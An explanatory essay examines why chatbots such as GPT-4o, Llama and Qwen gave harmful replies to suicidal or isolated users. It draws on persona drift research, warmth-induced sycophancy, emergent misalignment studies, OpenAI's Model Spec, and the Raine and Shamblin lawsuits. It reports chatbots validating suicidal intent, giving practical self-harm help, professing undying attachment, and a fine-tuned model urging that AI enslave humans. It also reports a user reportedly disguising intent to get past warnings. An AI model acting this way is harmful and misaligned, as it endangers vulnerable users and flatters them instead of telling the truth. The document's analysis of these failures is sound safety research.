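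While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers told each model to play 275 different roles, from consultant to ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the activations over all the replies in which the model really played a given role, which yielded one list of numbers for that role. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the normal average and the average over the fully played roles:

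$$v \;=\; \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of the activations, and $v$ is a direction in activation space. The projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far a new set of activations $h$ lies along that direction. A high value means the model is writing much as it does when it acts as the assistant.

The team also used a standard statistical method to find the main way the roles differed, and got nearly the same direction. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards and ghosts were at the other. When the researchers pushed the activations toward the assistant end, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that asked them to play a villain. Pushing the activations strongly the other way often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

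The team had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what moves a model along the axis. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice, and demands that the model describe its own experience.

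"Drift" may be a misleading name, though, because the model's position seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on how long the conversation has lasted. The content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. In one test, a user got Qwen to play a criminal and then asked a series of practical questions. The model returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful request about half the time. A long conversation about despair may keep a model away from its assistant character mainly because each new message is about despair.

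In another test, a simulated user grew attached to Llama. The model's replies were cautious at first, but it later claimed never to have met anyone like this user. Its position on the axis slowly fell during the conversation. Near the end, the user no longer wanted to talk to anyone else and wrote of wanting to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed this as an escape from pain and did not treat the message as an emergency. In a similar conversation, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever, and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

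The researchers then replayed the same user messages while limiting the drift. Their method, activation capping, adjusts the activations whenever the projection falls below a chosen minimum $\tau$:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - v\,\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

Suppose $v$ has length one and $\tau$ is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum in the formula is zero and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the formula adds two units of $v$, which brings it up to 5. The team set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical value and applied the rule in several layers at once.

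With capping, Llama's replies treated the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress and suggested that the user contact other people. Qwen's replies still offered support but encouraged real-world connections. When prompts told the models to adopt a harmful persona, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%. It did not reduce overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

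The researchers changed one thing inside the model and the replies improved, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation. However, the conversations about suicide and isolation are individual examples with simulated users, and none of the three models is a leading commercial system. Distance from the assistant character also isn't harmful in itself, since the angel and demon characters are about equally far from it but the demon gives more harmful answers.

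ChatGPT's growing familiarity with Shamblin looks like the same phenomenon, but it could equally have come from a switch to a new model, saved memories or imitation of his style. Nobody has published measurements of GPT-4o's activations that would distinguish these causes.

Persona drift is best seen as a weakness of language models in general. Lu and colleagues found that the assistant axis was already meaningful in base models. Pushing these models toward the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as people like therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a spiritual purpose. The assistant and its alternatives therefore both originate in the text the model first learned from. RLHF and the other stages of later training make the assistant the default, but Lu and colleagues write that this training "only loosely tethers" a model to it.

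### What training for warmth does

Many developers also try to give the assistant a warm character. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this warmth makes models less reliable. They took chatbot replies from real conversations, had a language model rewrite them in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

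Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the model and the subject. The paper's summary gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings to the same questions:

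| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11 points |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Users' anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap between the warm and original models. In the paper's illustration, a user says they are feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees. This takes only one message, so it is relevant to why emotional conversations go wrong, but not to why long ones do.

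Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate whatever the style of the training data, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. Warmth therefore probably caused the warm models' additional errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

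The warm models refused dangerous requests about as often as the originals, so warmth is a poor explanation for the practical help Adam Raine allegedly received. It can help explain why a chatbot agrees with a hopeless or deluded user.

These results make it look harder to teach a model to correct people warmly. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the models' tone, but the models also became more agreeable. They suggest that people who write warmly are often reluctant to contradict others, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn that reluctance too. A company would probably have to include many warm corrections in its training examples to separate the two.

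This training used no reward model or human preferences. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), points out that the trade-off between warmth and reliability can therefore arise without preference optimisation. The data is at fault in the sense that the models learned more from the examples than the people who made them intended. RLHF could still produce the same trade-off if raters reward warmth.

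OpenAI's safety training may add to the difficulty. The company says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to shift into "supportive, empathic language" when someone wants to hurt themselves. The policy is humane and may well prevent harm, but it calls for the most warmth with the users for whom warm models were least accurate. The study tested factual questions, not conversations about suicide, so how far the two effects combine is unknown.

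### Earlier replies and saved memories

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it, including its own earlier replies. If a chatbot has agreed several times that the user's family doesn't understand him, agreeing again fits the conversation better than suddenly disagreeing.

An invented example shows how quickly harmful replies could build up. Suppose a chatbot validates a dangerous belief in 5% of its replies at the start of a conversation, and each earlier validating reply multiplies the odds of another by 1.65. After four such replies, the chance that the next one also validates the belief is about 28%, and after eight it is about 74%. Most conversations would never get that far, but those that did would contain long runs of harmful replies, as Shamblin's did.

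In the conversation that the New York and London researchers wrote, the user began with curiosity about eccentric but harmless ideas. One of the researchers told Futurism that the chatbot "reinforced and validated" these ideas, which let them escalate. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes patients who ask for something more extreme as soon as a chatbot relaxes a boundary. In such cases, the chatbot's reply influences both the user's next message and its own next reply.

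In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a conversation's length from the model's tendency to copy its earlier replies. They estimated how much 100 extra messages changed a behaviour after allowing for how often it had already appeared in the chatbot's replies. The extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 points and the rate of replies professing a relationship with the user by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The model therefore does more than copy its earlier replies, but the analysis cannot show what else it responds to.

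In these data, the chatbot became more attached and less protective with the extra messages, but they had no clear effect on sycophancy or on practical help with harm. This does not fit well with the explanation that safeguards fail in long conversations because the chatbot becomes more sycophantic.

Any language model continues patterns, with or without RLHF. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were given the same validating conversation as the other models and still told the user to get help, so training can teach a model to break the pattern.

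Memory extends the problem beyond a single conversation. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, the median conversation had 14 messages, though a few very long ones raised the average to about 82. Without memory, a new chat starts with no trace of the old one, but a chatbot with memory may start with the user's nicknames, grievances and beliefs already in its input.

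There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o replied again to the messages in the logs and gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The researchers had expected a large drop because they had picked these stretches of conversation for their harmful replies. But the test also left out saved memories and everything more than 20 messages back. According to Stanford's project page, such omissions may make the evaluation underestimate the problem in real use. None of the experiments described here switches memory on and off while keeping the messages the same.

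A lack of memory between chats can also be dangerous. Someone may express suicidal intent in one chat and ask an apparently innocent question in the next, and a model without access to the earlier chat would have no basis for treating the question as risky. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately in this situation. Developers decide what a product stores from past chats and for what purpose, and that decision has little to do with RLHF.

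In 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which carry safety-relevant context forward. By the company's measure, they improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. If that figure is right, some unsafe replies happened because the model lacked information about the user, not because a long history had weakened the effect of its training. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they sometimes contain mistakes, which may affect the model's replies to someone in crisis.

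## Could the cause lie outside the reward?

Training on human approval can't be the only cause of replies that encourage suicide. The base model GPT-3 gave such a reply in 2020, before OpenAI trained it on human approval to build InstructGPT. Other factors may also have contributed to such replies in later products, including the fiction a chatbot is asked to continue, the rules its developer wrote, and the systems around the model.

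### Imitation of human text

*Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, describes how the health technology company Nabla tried GPT-3 on medical tasks ranging from booking appointments to diagnosis. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text, without human feedback.

In the mental health test, a mock patient wrote that he felt very bad and wanted to kill himself. GPT-3 replied that it was sorry and could help. When he asked whether he should do it, GPT-3 answered, "I think you should," according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

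RLHF is therefore not necessary for a model to endorse suicide. The usual explanation is imitation, since people have written a great deal of despairing and cruel text, and a model trained to predict text learns to produce it. But the exchange may instead come from patterns in ordinary dialogue. "I can help you with that" is a stock phrase in customer service, and people who ask "should I?" are often told yes. A model could combine these patterns without having learned anything from cruel text.

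GPT-3's answers also varied a lot. When a mock patient wrote that he felt sad and didn't know what to do, it suggested a walk, a visit to a friend and recycling old gadgets, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Riera and colleagues found that GPT-3 could give opposite answers to the same input at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and at zero the answer was always the same. They published one reply that endorsed suicide but didn't say how many times they had tried, so the test doesn't show how often GPT-3 gave such replies.

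A model that imitates human writing would give both kind and cruel replies to similar messages, as GPT-3 did, whereas a model trained to win approval would lean towards what the user seems to want. Gemini's abuse of a student who had asked a homework question fits imitation much better, because he had done nothing to invite it. The replies to Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin are less like GPT-3's, because they supported the user's side for weeks. Random draws from human writing would not do that, although a model that imitates its own earlier replies might.

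Later training has also changed the models a great deal. Nearly every chatbot in the audit by Nepal and colleagues recommended outside help in its first reply, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a raw text predictor. Nabla's test cannot show whether GPT-4o's harmful replies were left over from text prediction or whether later training made them more common.

### Staying in the story

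On companion apps, a model plays a lover, a friend or a fictional hero. A model that does this well writes replies that suit the character and the plot, and it may treat a user's message about death as part of the story. If this is the cause, the same message should get a protective reply when the model isn't playing a character. The approval explanation doesn't predict this difference unless users approve of different things inside and outside a story.

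The line that Sewell Setzer's mother quotes from his last conversation fits role-play well. So does Eliza's question to the Belgian man about why he had not died sooner. Few users would rate that question highly, but it suits a melodramatic character. The missions that Gemini allegedly gave Jonathan Gavalas resemble the plot of a thriller.

Role-play explains the main ChatGPT cases less well. Raine, Shamblin and Alice Carrier were mostly writing about their own lives to an assistant that was not playing an assigned character.

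In Raine's case, fiction was instead a reason for answering. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's argument that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself had suggested a fictional purpose. Even if he did mislead it, months of messages about suicide in the conversation were good grounds for doubting the excuse. A chatbot can fail to judge a request in context, as ChatGPT did here, without playing any character.

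In companion apps, the effects of role-play may also be hard to separate from those of rater approval. If raters give lower scores to replies that interrupt a romance, the model learns from the reward to stay in the story.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can also change a model's character by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked it a selected set of unrelated, open-ended questions. It gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

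The controls suggest why. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security, training on the same code had no such effect. In the original examples, the assistant deceived the user, as a malicious assistant would, and training on many of them apparently made the model more like a malicious assistant in general.

OpenAI's researchers followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They got similar results by training models on wrong advice in a single field, such as health, and by rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning. They compared the models' internal activations before and after training, using a tool that splits activations into simpler patterns. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active in text about morally questionable characters.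 Strengthening it in a normal model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in an affected model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired the affected models.

The model in these experiments learns the malicious character by imitating human text, and later narrow training makes that character more likely to appear. The experiments also suggest that if users reward bad medical advice, a model might learn not only to please people who ask about their health but also to be careless or malicious about everything.

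There is no public evidence that this happened in any product involved in a death. If it had, the product would have given harmful replies on unrelated subjects too, and GPT-4o's many users would probably have noticed malicious answers about coding and history. The replies quoted in the lawsuits are also mostly tender, unlike those of Betley's model. Gemini's homework reply is closer in tone to that model's, but a single reply is weak evidence of a general change, and Google has not linked it to any particular training.

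The experiment by Williams and colleagues is also some evidence against a broad change, because the model that learned to target a few simulated users did no worse on public tests. The effects of harmful training can apparently stay narrow, although those tests would not detect every kind of malice.

### What did OpenAI's rules allow?

A chatbot can also give a bad reply because its developer's rules permit it. In that case, training has worked as intended, and more of it would not help. For example, in the *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed in October 2025, Raine's parents allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on suicide twice before their son died.

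The written rules exist in dated versions, so much of this claim can be checked.

| Version | Requests for self-harm content | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Not covered in the passage the parents quote |
| May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | Let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, do not change or quit the conversation |
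| February 2025 | Same ban, plus advice to seek immediate help if danger is imminent | Fuller advice on empathy, and never change or quit the conversation |

OpenAI used the 2022 rules, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, in fine-tuning ChatGPT. Under these rules, the people writing replies had to refuse requests for certain kinds of inappropriate content with a line such as "I can't answer that". Fortune (2023) described the same instruction long before the lawsuit. The parents read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted wording covers only requests for content. Someone who writes that he wants to die is not obviously requesting content that promotes or depicts self-harm.

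OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), five days before it launched GPT-4o. In that draft, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a rule, which users cannot override, while the instruction not to quit the conversation is only a default. *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the family's lawyers, wrongly reverses this priority when it calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one.

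The second alleged relaxation came in February 2025, two months before Raine's death. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) moved self-harm from a group of prohibited content, such as instructions for weapons, to a heading about taking "extra care in risky situations". The ban kept the same wording and the highest authority. The parents acknowledge the wording in their full complaint, although the lawyers' summary describes the change as downgrading the ban to a duty to take care. OpenAI's staff may have taken the new heading as a sign of the company's priorities, but encouragement and practical help were still unacceptable.

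The parents also argue that a chatbot cannot stay in a conversation about suicide without reinforcing it. But good crisis counsellors do this, and so does OpenAI's sample reply, which declines to answer a question about methods, recommends a crisis line and offers to keep listening. The parents' criticism is stronger for conversations that have already gone wrong. "Never" allows no exceptions, and neither the ban nor the advice on empathy covers a user who has described several attempts and refused every suggestion of help.

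Another instruction may have mattered more. OpenAI told its models to assume best intentions and, in the section on illicit behaviour, never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The parents apply this to self-harm, which has its own section, so their reading is open to dispute. But a model that learned not to ask about intent in general would tend to answer an ambiguous practical question from a boy at risk when it should ask why he wants to know.

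#### Did the model follow the rules?

Permissive rules are unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the worst replies broke the rules. OpenAI's February rules forbade enabling self-harm, normalising harmful behaviour and pretending to know what the user is going through. ChatGPT allegedly did all three when it answered Raine's technical questions, told him he owed nobody his survival and offered to help with a farewell letter. The rules can explain why it kept talking to him, but they explain little of what it wrote.

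The timing of the *Model Spec*'s influence is also uncertain. OpenAI said in the May 2024 draft that it had not yet used the document in that form, though parts came from earlier instructions for RLHF. GPT-4o came out five days later, so the published text can hardly have shaped the launch version directly. The effect on later updates is hard to date because OpenAI noted in the February 2025 version that its products did not yet fully reflect the rules. The next version is dated 11 April 2025, the day Raine died, so it came too late to affect his case.

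The lawyers' summary links the February change to a rise in the share of Raine's chats containing self-harm language, from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. The share could have risen because the relaxation made ChatGPT more dangerous, or because Raine's condition was getting worse for some other reason. Comparing many other users' chats before and after the change would provide much better evidence, but only OpenAI has the data.

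OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explained the February revision at the time as a commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told TIME that relaxing the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The documents don't give engagement as a reason, so his claim about motive needs other evidence. When the allegation became public, OpenAI declined to discuss the details and said it continually refines its systems to protect users, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

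In court, OpenAI argues that Raine broke its terms of use. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes Edelson's reply that the boy had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". ChatGPT did follow its rule against quitting a conversation, but it broke its ban on enabling self-harm.

#### How rules reach the reward

A company's written policy can affect the reward, because the people who judge replies for the company follow its instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes the Spec as guidance for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. A rule can therefore change which replies raters prefer, and the reward model will learn that change as if it were the raters' own taste.

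In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user writes that he might kill himself, and the assistant briefly replies that it is not a therapist, encourages him to find one and gives a crisis line. The February rules list this reply as a violation. OpenAI prefers a longer reply that begins with sympathy and contains the same kind of referral. A rater who followed this example carefully would reward warmth and referral together, but one who remembered only that brief referrals are bad might start to favour warmth alone.

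According to Raine's parents, a group of clinicians published an open letter in September 2025 asking that ChatGPT answer any suicidal message by saying that it is not human, cannot give the support the user needs, and wants the user to contact someone they trust or call 988. This is close to the reply OpenAI lists as a violation. Better training could not settle this disagreement, which is about what a good reply is.

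### Flags, cut-offs and testing

A harmful reply reaches a user only if the model produces it and nothing else in the product stops it. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* describes ChatGPT as a system of several models, with a separate layer that checks content. Weak or missing checks could therefore let harmful replies through, whatever the reward favoured. If so, the same model should do more harm in a product with weaker checks. This fits the finding by Cantor and colleagues that chatbots answered very risky questions much less often on their public websites than through the API.

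OpenAI's system allegedly flagged 377 messages in Raine's case and rated 23 of them as self-harm content with more than 90% confidence. Those 23 would therefore have passed even a threshold set high to avoid false alarms. His parents allege that the saved memories also recorded his age and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". They say nothing in the product used this information to interrupt him or alert a person.

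Detection also failed at least once. The last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. The parents use the flags as evidence that OpenAI could have acted, and they cite the company's claim of up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. The score suggests the system was much less accurate than that on images whose meaning depended on earlier messages. Acting on every flag would have helped on many days, but perhaps not when he uploaded that photograph.

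The Los Angeles Times reports that the family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone discusses methods of suicide or self-harm. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI already had this ability, citing ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce a copyrighted book or draw a public figure. But in these examples, ChatGPT declined one request and the user could continue the conversation. The refusals show that OpenAI could block a particular answer, which might have been enough to stop the practical help, but they are weaker evidence that it could end a conversation.

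Closing a conversation has its own risks. A person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may feel rejected, and can open a new chat in which the model has no information about them. Blocking the reply and showing the person how to reach human help would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it already blocked some replies that went against ChatGPT's training. It also said that ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions, but that is a mild response to someone planning suicide.

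#### Was GPT-4o tested properly?

Raine's parents also allege that Sam Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They quote an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." Some of the rushed work they describe was done by the preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, so giving that team more time might not have revealed anything about how the model replies to suicidal teenagers.

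The parents' stronger evidence comes from the document OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. They report that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% when the tests had several rounds of conversation, so a perfect score on single messages did not guarantee one in longer conversations. The parents infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-message tests before releasing GPT-4o, but the scores don't prove that. The longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, so their 26.5% failure rate is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

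OpenAI has since also added tests for emotional reliance, psychosis and mania to what *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes as longstanding measures for suicide and self-harm. Carrier's and Shamblin's growing dependence on ChatGPT, and Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions, would have fallen largely outside the older measures.

Poor testing explains why a company released a faulty model, but not why the model had the fault. A hurried launch is therefore compatible with approval, imitation or any of the other explanations.

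### Which causes could experiments separate?

The most useful experiment would give the same conversation to a model at each stage of its training. In the simple case where a reply either affirms a user's hopelessness or redirects the user, and all replies of one kind earn the same reward, the formula for reinforcement learning can be written as

$$\log\frac{P_\beta}{1-P_\beta}\;=\;\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}\;+\;\beta\,(r_1-r_0)$$

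Here $P_0$ is the share of affirming replies before reinforcement learning, and $P_\beta$ is the share afterwards. The rewards for affirming and redirecting are $r_1$ and $r_0$. Imitation, example replies and the conversation so far all affect the first term on the right, while the reward affects only the second.

Suppose a base model affirms hopelessness in 20% of its replies. Fine-tuning on good examples lowers this to 5%, and reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours affirmation by one point at $\beta = 1$, then raises it to 12.5%. The last stage more than doubled the share, but someone who compared only the first and last models would conclude that training had made the model safer and that imitation caused the remaining affirmations. Bad replies from a base model, like the one Nabla got, therefore don't show that the reward played no part in a later model's bad replies.

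Role-play is easier to test, because researchers can keep the user's messages fixed and change only whether the model has been told to play a character. They could also add a message from the user saying plainly that the story is over. If the replies become protective, the role-play probably caused the harmful ones. Researchers could test for a broader change in the model's character by asking a suspect version of GPT-4o the unrelated questions that Betley and colleagues used, and OpenAI could look for the toxic persona pattern in its activations.

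*SpecEval* (2025) compares replies with the developer's own rules, which can distinguish policy failures from training failures. A harmful reply that follows the rules suggests a problem with the rules, while one that breaks them suggests a problem with training or the product. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the raters' own preferences, two groups could judge the same replies to suicidal messages, one with OpenAI's instructions and one without. If only the instructed group preferred replies that left out the referral, the instructions would be the likely cause, even though the model would have learned the harmful behavior through its reward.

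## Did the replies cause the deaths, and how do courts treat the question?

Fully explaining why ChatGPT wrote a reply would not show whether the reply changed what the user did. The lawsuits over these deaths combine three claims, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the reply was harmful, meaning it was dangerous for that user to receive, which a clinician can usually judge from the chat log. The second is that the reply contributed to the death, meaning the person would have lived, or lived longer, if the chatbot had answered well. The third is that the training caused the reply, meaning the same model, trained differently, would not have written it.

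A chat log shows what the chatbot said, but it is much weaker evidence of what would have happened after a better reply. When ChatGPT praised Zane Shamblin's farewell note, he had already set a deadline, and nobody can know whether another answer would have stopped him. Adam Raine allegedly wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. If he took that advice, the reply removed one chance of rescue, which is about as close as a transcript can come to showing an effect.

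### OpenAI's defence in Raine

OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit on 25 November 2025. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI called Adam's death "a tragedy" but argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it.

OpenAI relies partly on its claim that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, Bloomberg Law reported. His parents allege that the company's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. If both numbers are right, there was roughly one referral for every four flagged messages. The referral count also leaves out ChatGPT's other replies, including one that advised him not to confide in his mother.

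OpenAI also says in its filing that he told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, in the days and weeks before he died, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. This history makes it more plausible that he would have died without ChatGPT, although most people with suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. It doesn't show that the replies had no effect, because a bad reply may do the most damage to someone who is already at risk. His messages about this history were also a good reason for ChatGPT to respond carefully.

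OpenAI's most contested argument is that the user misused ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's claim, first reported by NBC News, that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI's terms forbid users from asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on its output as their only source of facts.

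The word "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Model Spec, which had included advice on replying to suicidal users since its first draft in May 2024. The terms also don't account for replies he hadn't asked for.

J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability. He said ChatGPT was the last thing Adam talked to and had given him "a last pep talk". According to a response to the filing quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI has no explanation for Adam's final hours. That timing does not in itself make ChatGPT a cause. What it wrote to him matters more, and it is unclear from OpenAI's total number of referrals whether any came that night.

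The public has only excerpts from one side and a count from the other, and can't check either against the full transcripts because OpenAI submitted them to the court under seal, The Decoder reports. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity, which is a fair reason for the seal.

### How many users would have died anyway?

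The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about 9 in every 100,000. In August 2025, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, including 67.7 million in the United States. Both user figures appear in a memorandum by the plaintiffs' lawyers that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

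If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and its users died by suicide at the world's average rate, the expected number of deaths in a year would be

$$700{,}000{,}000\times\frac{9}{100{,}000}=63{,}000$$

or about 1,200 a week. For the American users alone, a US rate of about 15 per 100,000 gives around 10,000 deaths a year. These are rough numbers, because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age, health and where they live.

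A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. Lawyers and reporters could find that many people who had confided in ChatGPT before they died even if it made no difference to any of them. But the small number of lawsuits can't rule out an effect either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, about 630 more people would die each year, but few of these deaths might lead to lawsuits because most of the families might never see the chats. There might be just as many lawsuits if ChatGPT lowered the risk by 1%, which would mean about 630 fewer deaths a year.

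National statistics are too coarse to show whether the replies caused deaths. A 1% increase in suicides among American weekly users would add about 100 deaths to a national total of about 49,000, and chance alone can move that total by a couple of hundred from one year to the next.

Lawsuits also concern particular deaths rather than the average effect. Suppose ChatGPT prevents 1,000 suicides a year and contributes to 370 others. There would be 630 fewer deaths overall, and OpenAI could truthfully claim that its product saves lives, but the families of the 370 people who died could each still have a good case.

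The base-rate argument shows only that we can't infer from the number of cases that chatbots caused the deaths. It does not rebut the evidence of a particular transcript in which a chatbot encouraged someone to die.

### What do studies of users show?

To estimate the average effect, researchers have to compare people who differ in their use of chatbots but are otherwise alike. In the month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but not to different amounts of use. The link they found between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore only a correlation. They also measured outcomes such as loneliness and dependence, not self-harm.

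The experiments on sycophantic AI by Cheng and colleagues are better evidence that replies can change people, because they used random assignment. But they measured only what participants intended to do about ordinary quarrels.

Chatbots may also help. Researchers at Dartmouth College reported in 2025 on a trial of 210 adults, in which symptoms of depression fell more over four weeks among those who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, than among those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the result may not apply to an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot.

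Replika users have reported that the app kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts, and psychiatrists' notes describe 38 patients who were possibly harmed. These sources bear more directly on causation, but neither has a comparison group.

None of these studies compares suicides or suicide attempts among chatbot users with those among similar people who don't use chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase in suicide deaths, such a study would need about 950 deaths in total, assuming two equal groups and the usual 5% significance level. At the world's average suicide rate, researchers would have to follow nearly ten million people for a year.

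Suicide attempts are far more common than deaths, so a study of attempts could include fewer people, provided that researchers could link medical records to chatbot use. Without medical records, OpenAI could still compare how often users in each group of its A/B tests went on to express suicidal intent. It would be wrong to assign anyone to a version that the company expected to be dangerous, but OpenAI could look back at tests it has already run. These include the test before the April 2025 update, though that test may have included too few users for a clear answer.

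### What have the courts decided?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's replies caused a suicide. The rulings so far are about whether and where lawsuits can continue.

The earliest important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed the claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. Lawyers disagree about whether the court also decided that the chatbot is a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. They probably differ because of the stage of the case. A judge deciding whether a lawsuit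 can proceed assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court could treat the chatbot as a product for that purpose without settling the question for trial.

Character.AI had also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its chatbots write. According to National Law Review, the court let the company raise this argument but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. The case then settled, so the court made no finding on whether the character's replies contributed to Setzer's death.

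#### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are now before one judge in California. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped 12 of them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431) so that a single judge could handle the questions they share. The grouping is not a finding on whether the allegations are true. OpenAI supported it. Adam Raine's father and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it, perhaps because the order also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was appointed.

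That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. He does not appear to have set a trial date.

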